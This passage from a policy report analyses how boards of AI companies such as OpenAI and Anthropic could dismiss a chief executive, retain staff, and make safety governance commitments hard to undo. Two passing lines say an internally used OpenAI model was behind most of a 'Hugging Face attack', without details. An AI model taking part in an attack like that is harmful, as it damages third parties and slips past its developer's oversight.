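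Ordinary stockholders can ask for a plan but can't force Anthropic to adopt one. *Examining the Impact of SEC Guidance Changes on CEO Succession* describes how the labor union LIUNA asked the grocery chain Whole Foods in 2009 to publish a detailed succession policy. The union wanted the board to review the policy every year, maintain an emergency plan and start preparing for an expected departure at least three years ahead. In October 2009, the staff of the US securities regulator made it harder for companies to keep such proposals off the ballot. But at Anthropic, the founders' majority could defeat any such proposal.

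### Research on forced departures and interim leaders

Boards of large US companies dismiss only about 2% of chief executives a year, according to the economist Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). To explain such a low rate, Taylor had to assume in his model that directors behaved as if each dismissal cost stockholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that amount to directors' reluctance to act against an entrenched chief executive rather than to a real loss, and estimated that companies would be worth 3% more without that reluctance.

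Companies tend to do better after replacing their chief executive. In *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (2004), Mark Huson, Paul Malatesta and Robert Parrino examined about 1,300 changes of chief executive at large US companies between 1971 and 1994. Profitability relative to other companies fell before the change and rose afterwards, and it rose more when the new chief executive came from outside the company. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since companies often recover from an unusually bad period.

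*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, offers more convincing evidence of cause and effect. Startups that replaced a founder did worse on average, but investors may have replaced founders at companies already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 states' laws on noncompete agreements, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any particular startup. Using this method, they found that replacing a founder improved a startup's performance.

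These findings would encourage a board that thinks its chief executive is bad at the job, but a mission-guarding board may need to dismiss one whose business is thriving. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015). They found that the chance of dismissal doubled when an industry's performance, which the chief executive did not control, fell from among its best to among its worst. Chief executives are evidently easier to remove in bad times. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman a year after ChatGPT's launch, when the company was growing fast.

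In *Performance Changes Following Top Management Dismissals* (1995), David Denis and Diane Denis found that forced resignations resulted more often from events such as takeover attempts and pressure from large stockholders than from a board's normal oversight. A mission-guarding board may have to remove a chief executive against the wishes of large stockholders, and none of these studies covered enough such cases to show how they usually end.

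Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel studied successions at US public companies in *The Use of an Interim CEO During Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (2010). Companies that appointed an interim chief executive performed worse and had a higher long-term risk of failure, particularly when the interim leader was not the board's chair. The interim leaders did not necessarily cause the harm, because the boards that needed one may already have been badly run. But a chair who takes over has authority that a suddenly promoted deputy lacks, which supports having a director as the second candidate.

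Interim leaders who want the permanent job may also make decisions to improve their chances of getting it. *Passing Probation* (2015), by Guoli Chen and colleagues, found that they tended to make reported earnings look better and that doing so made promotion more likely. At an AI company, an interim leader hoping to win over employees and investors might approve a release that the board would prefer to delay. A board could avoid this by choosing someone who has agreed not to be a candidate, though employees may see that person as a caretaker.

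### Uber's investors and Travis Kalanick

Uber, the ride-hailing company, removed its founder with less preparation than OpenAI's board needed. In early 2017 a former engineer described sexual harassment at the company, and Uber hired a law firm to investigate its culture. Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive, took leave in June. A week later, two partners from the venture capital firm Benchmark brought him a letter from five large investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, demanding his resignation. He resigned that day but kept his board seat.

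The investors had no successor ready. A committee of 14 executives ran Uber for about ten weeks, until the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, then the head of the travel company Expedia. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, less than a tenth of the staff, whereas 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter to its board. Unlike OpenAI's employees, Uber's had no offer of the same jobs at another company under their former chief executive.

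Uber's experience suggests that a named successor is not always necessary if the company's investors support the dismissal. Kalanick couldn't threaten to take the investors' money elsewhere, because the investors themselves were asking him to leave. Months of scandals, reported in detail, had also weakened him. OpenAI's directors had neither advantage, so a plan would have been more useful to them than to Uber's investors.

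Kalanick still caused trouble as a director. Benchmark sued him in August over his right to fill three board seats, and in September he filled two of them without consulting the rest of the board. Noam Wasserman found in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) that half the founders of 212 US startups were no longer chief executive after three years. A board that removes a founder but leaves them with a seat or votes may have to deal with them for years.

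### Who could dismiss Altman or Amodei today

OpenAI Group's board could dismiss Altman by majority vote. If it refused, the OpenAI Foundation could replace the Group's directors with people who would dismiss him. This second option adds little, because most directors sit on both boards. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could vote to replace the Group's directors but have no vote on who runs the Group. The Safety and Security Committee cannot dismiss anyone.

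Fortune (2026) overstated Altman's role when it reported that he selected the current board himself, because Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss him and the departing directors negotiated over the first two new members. But everyone who has joined since the dismissal knows that the other directors who voted for it lost their seats.

OpenAI has not published a succession plan or named an emergency successor, and as a private company it does not have to. According to Parekh, it is aiming for a stock offering in 2027. If it lists on the NYSE, it will have to publish guidelines on succession, but it can avoid this by choosing Nasdaq.

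Anthropic's board can also dismiss Amodei. The LTBT's trustees cannot do it themselves, but the four directors they elect could outvote the founders' three directors if all four voted for it. If one of those four seats were empty, the vote could tie. The founders' directors could also prevent a vote by staying away, unless Anthropic's bylaws set a lower quorum than Delaware's default, which requires a majority of the full board to be present. The three remaining trust-elected directors would fall one short of that majority.

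Amodei could then keep much of his influence. The trust can't remove him as a director, because the founders control the election to his seat. He might also remain in Founder LLC, which casts the founders' votes. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, lists the ways a founder can lose membership: quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Dismissal over a disagreement about safety does not obviously fit any of them. The definition of cause therefore affects both the severance the company pays and who controls its votes.

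Some of the relevant documents are public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists bylaws, a severance document and the trust and founder agreements among the papers filed with the stock offering. Two irrevocable proxies also let the chief executive, Amodei, vote shares that belong to two charities. A removal plan should establish whether he keeps those votes or they pass to his successor. Those votes would not outweigh the founders' majority, but they could matter once the founders' special share has lapsed. No published account of the filing names an emergency successor.

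### Planning without starting a conspiracy

A board that prepares a dismissal in secret can look like plotters when the news comes out. It also cuts itself off, as OpenAI's directors did, from people who could tell it that the plan won't work. But a board that consults widely gives the chief executive time to lobby directors, make promises to employees or arrange jobs elsewhere for his whole team, which is why OpenAI's directors kept their plan quiet.

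An annual review removes part of the dilemma. If every spring the independent directors update the succession plan and ask the candidates whether they would still serve, doing so reveals nothing in a year when they have doubts about the chief executive. The NYSE applies the same reasoning to directors' meetings without management. The commentary on its rules says companies should schedule these regularly, partly to prevent "any negative inference" when directors call one.

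The chief executive, however, usually takes part in the annual succession review, even though it may lead to his replacement. Spencer Stuart advises boards to work with the chief executive on developing internal candidates. This is sensible for a retirement, but it lets him shape the list and learn who is on it. A mission-guarding board could keep two succession plans. The chief executive would help write the plan for retirement and illness. Only the independent directors and their lawyer would see the plan for dismissal, which would name the second candidate. The board should tell him that it has a dismissal plan and renews it every year, whatever it thinks of him.

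Some chief executives will take such planning as an insult, and candidates for the job may ask why the board expects to need it. The best time to start is therefore when the board hires someone or when relations are good. OpenAI's board could have started in 2019, when it set up the for-profit company. Starting now, with Altman a member of both boards, would be awkward but possible.

Gathering evidence is harder to make routine. The board could ask its own lawyer to interview each senior executive privately every year about the chief executive's performance. In 2023 such interviews would have given Murati and Sutskever a way to raise their concerns without using disappearing emails. Altman could have answered the complaints as part of an ordinary review, and employees would have found it harder to believe that the board had acted on a whim. Executives who fear for their jobs might still say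 little, particularly about matters known to only a few people.

Annual interviews also won't catch every problem in time. If a serious allegation arrives in October, the directors can't wait until spring, and the chief executive may find out once they start asking questions. A prepared board already has its successor, law firm and bank arrangements, so it needs to keep only the investigation secret. OpenAI's directors had to work on all of these at once, in the few weeks between the executives' complaints and the dismissal.

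## Keeping staff and partners in place after a board decision

Even a well-prepared dismissal can fail if the staff leave and another company hires them. At OpenAI, that danger grew within a weekend. By Monday, November 20, 2023, 490 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and 747 had signed by that night.

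### Why a threat of mass departure works

Few people want to be the first to resign, but many will resign once enough others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she does, which is the point where acting begins to do her more good than harm. FutureEd, an education research center, gives the example of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 riot. Without the person whose threshold is 1, only the first person would riot.

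Money helps set an employee's threshold. Suppose her shares are worth *S* if everyone stays, and lose value in proportion to *p*, the fraction of the staff who leave. A rival offers her a package worth *R*. She does better by leaving once *S*(1 − *p*) falls below *R*, so her threshold is *p* = 1 − *R*/*S*. If her shares are worth $8 million and the offer is worth $6 million, she will leave once more than 25% of her colleagues do. If the rival matches the full value of her shares, her threshold is zero and she loses nothing by going first.

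Microsoft was prepared to absorb OpenAI's staff and fully match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. It estimated the cost at about $25 billion, GeekWire reported from court filings. That is roughly $32 million for each of 770 employees.

The dismissal also made staying less valuable. Employees had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, but the buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. In the example, if his departure alone cut the employee's shares from $8 million to $5 million, the $6 million offer would be better even if nobody else left.

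The directors understood the threat similarly. Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Ilya Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported.

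The next example shows how much can depend on the first signatures on a staff letter. A company has 800 employees, who fall into six groups according to their thresholds for signing (invented for the example). In one case, the 50 most determined employees all sign at once. In the other, six of those 50 decide to hear the new chief executive speak first, and will sign only if 300 others do.

| People in the group | Signatures they need to see first | Running total if 50 start | Running total if 44 start |
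|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| 100 | 40 | 150 | 144 |
| 200 | 145 | 350 | 144 |
| 300 | 300 | 650 | 144 |
| 120 | 600 | 770 | 144 |
| 30 | Will never sign | 770 | 144 |

The final count falls from 770 to 144 because six people hesitate, although almost everyone has the same opinion of the dismissal in both cases. An outsider who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the first company's staff were far angrier.

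A board should not count on such luck. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes these cascades less sensitive to small differences. In the second case, the letter is one signature short of what the next group needs, so a single employee who signed on impulse would set off the rest. A board is safer if it raises thresholds across most of the staff. If each later group in the example needed to see 20 more signatures before signing, the letter would stop at 50 signatures.

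### Retention payments

A retention payment is money an employee receives only if she stays until a certain date. A payment of *B* raises her threshold to 1 − (*R* − *B*)/*S*. For the employee with $8 million in shares and a $6 million offer, a payment of $2 million would raise it from 25% to 50%.

The independent directors should keep money in an account of their own and promise in advance to pay named groups of employees six and twelve months after any change of chief executive. Paying first and demanding the money back from people who leave is legally risky, because California has largely banned such contracts since January 2026, though it still allows them for some signing bonuses.

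Payment from the pool should depend on doing the job, and an employee who publicly criticizes the board should still receive it. Otherwise the money would buy silence, and colleagues would reasonably treat it as a bribe.

OpenAI's board could not have afforded a useful retention pool in 2023. The nonprofit's $20.7 million in cash would have given each employee about $27,000. Today, paying $3 million each to the 300 people who would be hardest to replace would cost $900 million, less than half of 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. The Foundation would have to sell the shares to fund this well before any dispute.

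Even a large pool probably delays departures by only weeks. A rival can add the lost payment to its offer, as employers often do with forfeited bonuses, and the threshold then returns to its earlier level. Many long-serving employees are already rich. About 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report. About 75 reached the limit of $30 million each, and the rest averaged $8.3 million.

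### Share sales that do not depend on one executive

Employee share sales matter to a board because an employee who has sold shares loses less if the company's value falls. She has less financial reason to demand a dismissed chief executive's return, although she can also better afford to resign on principle. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). At OpenAI, employees had to have held their shares for two years to take part in the October 2025 sale, so the gains went to longer-serving staff. A newer researcher may still have nearly all her wealth at stake.

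Regular share sales on fixed dates would prevent the situation of November 2023, when one large payment for everyone was a few weeks away. The contract should bar the buyer from withdrawing because the chief executive has changed or employees have threatened to leave, and the buyer should put the money in escrow when the sale opens. Buyers will want a lower price in return, so employees would in effect pay for the protection.

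The company can also buy employees' shares itself. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, instead of bringing in investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank as it had before, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). That meant no outside investor could abandon the sale over a change of chief executive. Management could still have delayed it, so the board should set the dates and keep sole power to suspend a sale.

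Timing a dismissal around a share sale creates a legal problem that no contract fully solves. OpenAI's directors might have done better to wait until early December, when the sale valuing the company at $86 billion was due to close. But a buyer who paid that price and learned a day later that the board had been planning to dismiss Altman could have sued for fraud, since securities law also protects buyers of private shares. A board seriously considering a dismissal should therefore ask its lawyers whether to postpone the next sale. Postponing it without explanation could alert the staff, which is another reason for small, frequent sales.

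Anthropic's stock market listing removes part of the difficulty. Once any restrictions from the offering have expired, its employees can sell their shares to the public no matter who runs the company, but a fight over the leadership would still lower the price.

### Agreements not to recruit the staff as a group

A board can do little to stop employees from leaving. Since 2024, California's ban on most noncompete agreements has applied no matter where the employee signed. The state's courts have also become hostile to clauses that stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. So such a clause probably would not have kept Altman from calling the company's researchers once he was out.

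Sitting executives have less freedom to recruit colleagues for a competitor. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court held that a publisher's president breached his duty to the company by secretly helping a competitor recruit its staff. A board could remind its remaining executives of this duty, but suing a popular research chief would probably drive away more people than it kept.

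An agreement between companies not to hire each other's workers can break antitrust law. US authorities treat such a promise on its own as illegal, and sometimes as a crime. In 2010 the Justice Department accused six technology companies, including Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel, of making such promises. Those four later paid $415 million to settle a suit by employees.

Courts are more tolerant when the promise is reasonably necessary to a real collaboration. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld a staffing agency's promise not to recruit the employees of another agency that used it as a subcontractor. California courts may be stricter. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a state appeals court refused to enforce a clause that barred a client from hiring any of a consulting firm's employees, including those who had never worked on the client's project.

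To have a fair chance of surviving, a clause would therefore need to be narrow. For 90 days after a change of chief executive, the partner would make no offer to the staff as a whole or to entire teams. Individuals could still apply for jobs at the partner, and the company would tell its employees about the clause. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included a right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside OpenAI, which would have supported the argument that some limit was necessary. A company with such access can learn who its partner's best people are, which makes them easier to recruit.

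Such a clause would have ruled out Nadella's offer to hire everyone, but not offers from other companies. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also tried to recruit OpenAI's researchers that Monday (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. Any partner in Microsoft's position would resist promising not to hire the people it depended on while its competitors still could. It might accept the clause with an exception that applied once a competitor made a group offer, but Salesforce's offer would then have released Microsoft almost at once.

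A clause binding only Microsoft would still have been useful, because no other company could offer the staff both a license to OpenAI's technology and the supercomputers they already used. It would have been easier to get in 2019, when OpenAI was choosing its partner, than after Microsoft had invested billions. Mass hiring has since become more familiar. The commentator M.G. Siegler argues that Microsoft's plan to absorb OpenAI became the model for later deals in which a large company hires most of a startup's staff and licenses its technology, beginning with Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection.

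### Partner contracts that continue

Partners can also put pressure on a board by withholding money or computing power. Financing contracts often let an investor delay a payment after a "material adverse change" in the business, and some name key people whose departure has the same effect. Under a continuity clause, neither a change of chief executive nor the resignations that follow it would count as a material adverse change. It would also require the partner to keep supplying computing power at the agreed price for, say, six months, as long as the company paid its bills.

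These clauses don't restrict anyone's choice of employer, so they raise fewer legal problems than limits on hiring. But the partner might honor the contract and still help the other side. Microsoft did not need to cut off OpenAI's computers to help Altman in 2023. According to GeekWire, it had prepared the legal papers for its new subsidiary within about 32 hours of his dismissal.

Microsoft then influenced the settlement without a vote on OpenAI's board. On Tuesday Altman sent Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, the names of possible directors. Nadella rejected one of them, and Scott answered another with "Strong strong no". A contract could bar an investor from helping choose the members of a mission-guarding board, though private text messages would be hard to police. Disclosure may be more practical. The departing directors could insist that anyone proposing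 a candidate disclose which investors had been consulted.

### The first 72 hours

OpenAI's board promptly informed Microsoft, its main partner, and the company's staff, but it had nobody to argue its case. Mira Murati called Microsoft's Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal at noon on Friday, and the company held a staff meeting at 2 p.m. The directors had told Murati about the decision only the night before, and Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

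A board that has already prepared its statement, its successor and its agreements with partners could follow this plan.

| Time after the dismissal | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The hour before | Board chair and successor | Call the chief executives of the main partners, who agree first to keep the news confidential |
| Hour 0 | Board chair | Tell the chief executive, then send the same statement, with reasons, to the staff and the public |
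| Hours 1 to 3 | Successor and a director who voted for the decision | Hold a staff meeting; give dates for pay, the next share sale and retention payments |
| Hours 3 to 24 | Successor and team leaders | Meet small groups of researchers and engineers; ask partners to confirm in public that their contracts continue |
| Day 2 | Independent directors and their lawyer | Release documents that support the reasons; open a confidential line for employees |
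| Day 3 | Full board | Announce a search committee, a deadline and an outside review; answer the staff's questions in writing |

The small meetings on the first day may matter most. In a large meeting or a busy chat channel, employees mainly learn how angry their colleagues are, and that can push them past their thresholds. In a group of ten, someone with doubts about the chief executive may be willing to say so. The promises about pay and share sales also have to come early, so that a rival's offer isn't the only firm one staff have.

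Employees need to hear the reasons for a board's decision from someone who took part in it. On the Saturday of the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had not been a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. This information came from a manager, and the board itself had told staff little about its reasons.

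Lawyers will want the board to say as little as possible. They usually won't let it call anyone a liar, because that person may sue for defamation. They usually won't let it identify informants, who could face retaliation. They will also rule out quoting legal advice and predicting what the shares will be worth. The board must not threaten people who sign a protest letter, because US labor law protects many employees who protest together about their working conditions, and in some cases this covers protests over the loss of a manager.

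Most of these limits still allow a board to state facts. It can usually disclose how the directors voted, what an executive was required to report, and when he did not report it, if documents prove each point. "The board learned of the launch from social media" carries much less legal risk than "he deceived us", and employees can check it. The directors should also remember that their lawyers are mainly trying to prevent lawsuits. If silence will cause staff to leave, accepting some risk of a suit may be better.

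A listed company has less control over when it announces a board decision. Anthropic must now report a chief executive's departure to the securities regulator within four business days, and it can't share important news selectively with investors who might trade on it. Amazon and Google both own stock in Anthropic and supply it, so Anthropic could warn them early only if they had agreed to keep the news secret.

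### Employees who might support the board

Many employees of AI companies share the concerns that a mission-guarding board is meant to act on. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the 2023 crisis, testified that the directors who joined afterwards lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to support the argument that the company was abandoning its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune.

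The largest public sign of such concern is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees of several AI companies published in July 2026. It urges the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A copy of the public list shows 1,134 signatories on July 28, including 533 Anthropic employees and 330 OpenAI employees (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. In a letter that October, after OpenAI had dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI signatories, which fits a list that was still growing.

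The petition's signers did not promise to back a board against management. Dario Amodei signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI publicly agreed that the world may at some point need to slow development. Signing therefore took little courage, although 267 people still signed anonymously.

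The signatories also asked for a way to slow the whole industry. An employee can want that and still oppose a halt at her own company, because competitors would carry on. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for its stock offering to mean that the company, similarly, would not slow down on its own.

More recent reporting suggests deeper unease. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November. Many employees told Mills they no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

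OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. The report relies on anonymous sources and can't show how many of their colleagues agree. But it gives a board some reason to expect more support for stopping a release than for dismissing a chief executive. When a board stops a release, employees don't have to give up a leader they admire, their shares are usually at less risk, and the people who tested the model may already want the release stopped.

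The threshold model applies to supporters too. An engineer who privately agrees with the board may stay quiet because she thinks she is alone. The board could ask an outside firm to run a confidential survey on the first day and publish only the totals. It would have to publish them even if they showed little support, because employees would not trust later surveys if it withheld the results. The survey would therefore be risky for a board that suspects it has few supporters.

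### Are staff revolts legitimate?

One view of the 2023 revolt is that employees protected their own wealth at the expense of a public mission. They had a share sale pending, a rival was ready to match their pay, and they had good reason to think a more cautious company would be worth less. On this view, the nonprofit existed to make decisions that people with money at stake would dislike. If those people can reverse such a decision by refusing to work under it, the board is no more independent of financial interests than one elected by investors.

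The other view is that the directors made a serious mistake that only the staff could correct in time. The employees wrote in their letter that senior leaders had tried to address the board's concerns and that the directors had never produced evidence for their allegations, PYMNTS reported. No stockholder could vote the directors out, and a court or an attorney general would have needed months to act. The directors had also discussed merging OpenAI into a competitor that weekend. People who worry about unaccountable power in AI should welcome employees' ability to refuse to work for a board they believe is wrecking the company.

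Each view explains some of the signatures, but the letter doesn't show which. A guaranteed share sale and a published statement of reasons would help, because employees who still objected after getting both would be much harder to dismiss as greedy. The case for retention payments is less clear, since they could also keep people working for a board that had made a mistake.

Even if the staff were right about Altman, their demand that every director resign went beyond correcting one decision and gave Microsoft an opening to influence the choice of the nonprofit's new directors. Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the problem, according to Luciano-Adams. A company could give its employees a less damaging way to challenge a dismissal. They would hold a secret ballot a week after the board published its reasons. If two-thirds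 of employees voted against the dismissal, the board would have to submit the decision to an outside panel and follow its ruling. The employees could still walk out if they lost, but a panel that sided with them could restore the chief executive without removing any directors.

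## Making the arrangements hard to undo

A retention pool, a reserve of chips or a secure seat helps a board only if its opponents can't cancel it when a dispute begins. How hard that is depends mostly on which document contains the promise. At OpenAI, the rule that the Group's directors must ignore profit on safety questions is in the company's charter. The SSC's right to approve safety decisions is in a contract that OpenAI has not published. The details of the committee's powers are apparently in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024.

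### Where to write a promise

| Where the promise is | Who can change it | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The board, at any meeting | Hardly anyone outside the board |
| Bylaws, a company's internal rules | The stockholders, and usually the board as well | Stockholders and directors |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders, who must both agree | Stockholders and directors |
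| Contract | All the parties together | Any party |
| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names, and any beneficiaries |
| Settlement with an attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | The attorney general |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names, often a public official |

A board can reverse a resolution as quickly as it passed it. Boards usually create committees by resolution and can dissolve them the same way. This probably applies to the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, whose members KSL named as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

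A contract is stronger because neither side can change it alone, but this helps only if the two sides want different things. The directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards could agree on behalf of both sides to narrow the SSC's contractual powers, and only the attorneys general would be likely to object.

Amending a Delaware charter requires approval from the board and then from the stockholders. A mission-guarding body can therefore block any amendment if its directors hold a majority on the board and stay loyal to it. A class of shares also votes separately on any change that would harm its special rights. The charter can require a supermajority, which is a set share of the votes above one half, and only the same supermajority can then remove that requirement.

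Companies can get around a badly written charter by merging. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court held that a class of stock had no separate vote on a merger that changed its rights, because the charter protected the class only against amendments. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the charter also covered changes made by merger, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the class's vote. A clause that protects a mission-guarding board should therefore mention both mergers and reincorporation in another state, which gives the company a new charter.

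A Delaware PBC needs only a simple majority vote of its stock to give up its public purpose. The legislature lowered the threshold from two-thirds in 2020, so any PBC that wants a stricter rule has to write one into its own charter.

Statutes bind companies that would never have volunteered, but they often enforce commitments that a company writes itself. The threat of penalties then gives the company a reason to promise less. California's SB 53, for example, penalizes a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and with the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was written before SB 53 existed. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities,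 and to working with outside testers. The newer framework omits the halt and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with no more power over the business than any minority stockholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked it in court. After nearly a year they agreed not to object, in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

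Several of the concessions protect the others. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action:

- changing its mission
- amending its governance guidelines
- selling or merging material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating any other stock that can elect directors
- amending its charter in a way that harms the Class N holder

Without the rule on new stock, for instance, the Group could create shares that outvote the Foundation's without changing the Foundation's own shares. But directors who sit on both boards would be approving their own requests, so the consent rights are much more effective when somebody outside OpenAI is watching.

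The notice rule requires the Foundation to tell the attorneys general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. California must also get notice before either organization moves its headquarters out of the state. The notice rule covers fewer decisions than the Foundation's consent rights do. With the Foundation's approval, the Group could apparently sell an important asset or rewrite its governance guidelines without any warning to the attorneys general, as long as control did not change hands.

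An attorney general who receives notice of a deal can't veto it, and would have to persuade the Foundation to refuse it or ask a judge to stop it. Three weeks is long enough to seek a temporary order but far too short for a financial study like the one the two offices made of the restructuring. The California Attorney General's right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense helps, because his office can consult a banker without first finding money in its own budget. The money comes from a charity, but even a $10 million bill would be a tiny fraction of the Foundation's stake. The right covers only the transactions that require notice, so he can't use it to pay for an expert opinion on a dangerous model.

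The duty to consider only the mission applies to "safety and security issues", which include everything the SSC's members do and decide. Not For Private Gain criticized the duty for not covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. It is also uncertain what counts as a safety issue, since a decision to spend less on monitoring models could be a safety decision or an ordinary budget decision. The agreements require the SSC's powers to match its practice from before the restructuring, but the document describing that practice is private.

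Whether a promise legally binds a company can depend on which document contains it. In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. The attorneys general required the Group to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission, which a lawyer in the Delaware office called one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain argues that the promise is not legally binding because the Group left it out of its certificate of incorporation, which is its actual corporate charter. An attorney general could complain if the Group abandoned the Charter altogether, but would have trouble forcing it to stop competing.

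### Who can take OpenAI to court

The mission is to benefit humanity, but members of the public generally can't sue to enforce it. Stockholders can sue to enforce a company's charter, but the Group's investors would gain little by making it more cautious. The Foundation could also sue, though this is unlikely because its board overlaps with the Group's.

The attorneys general are therefore the main enforcers. They can act on a breach of the restructuring agreements and hold the Foundation's directors to their duties as directors of a charity. In principle, they could intervene if the Foundation kept Group directors who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet them twice a year, and the Group's senior executives at least quarterly. These meetings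 are too infrequent to catch a problem like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Enforcement also depends on two elected officials who have many other duties. A successor to either might care less about OpenAI, or more about the taxes and jobs it brings to the state. In California, a private group can sue in the state's name only if the attorney general allows it.

Dissenting directors could also help enforce the arrangements. California law lets a director of a charity sue colleagues who breach their duties. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a director who had sued could continue her case even though the board had not re-elected her. Otherwise a board could end a case by getting rid of the director who brought it. The statutes in that case cover charities incorporated in California, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Zico Kolter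 and Paul Christiano may not have the same protection. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to grant it by contract.

The officials who enforce the agreements can also relax them. A commentator quoted in Fortune in June 2026 said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the October 2025 terms because its structure was making a stock offering difficult. OpenAI has already persuaded both offices to accept the end of other arrangements that once looked permanent, including caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. But the same officials rejected OpenAI's first plan.

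### The compliance record

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in early September 2026, ten months after the restructuring.

| Status given by Not For Private Gain | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; control through Class N stock; unchanged mission; published Charter; SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets kept in California; consent rights; SSC's status and approval right; Kolter's observer role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
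| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety and security; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors on the Group's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policy and independent committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; an annual public report |

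"Presumed compliant" means no sign of a breach had become public. Including the uncertain item, there were nine promises out of 20 for which outsiders could not really tell whether OpenAI was complying. OpenAI could easily let outsiders verify some of these, for example by publishing the SSC's contract, or by confirming that the Group's three promised committees exist and naming their members.

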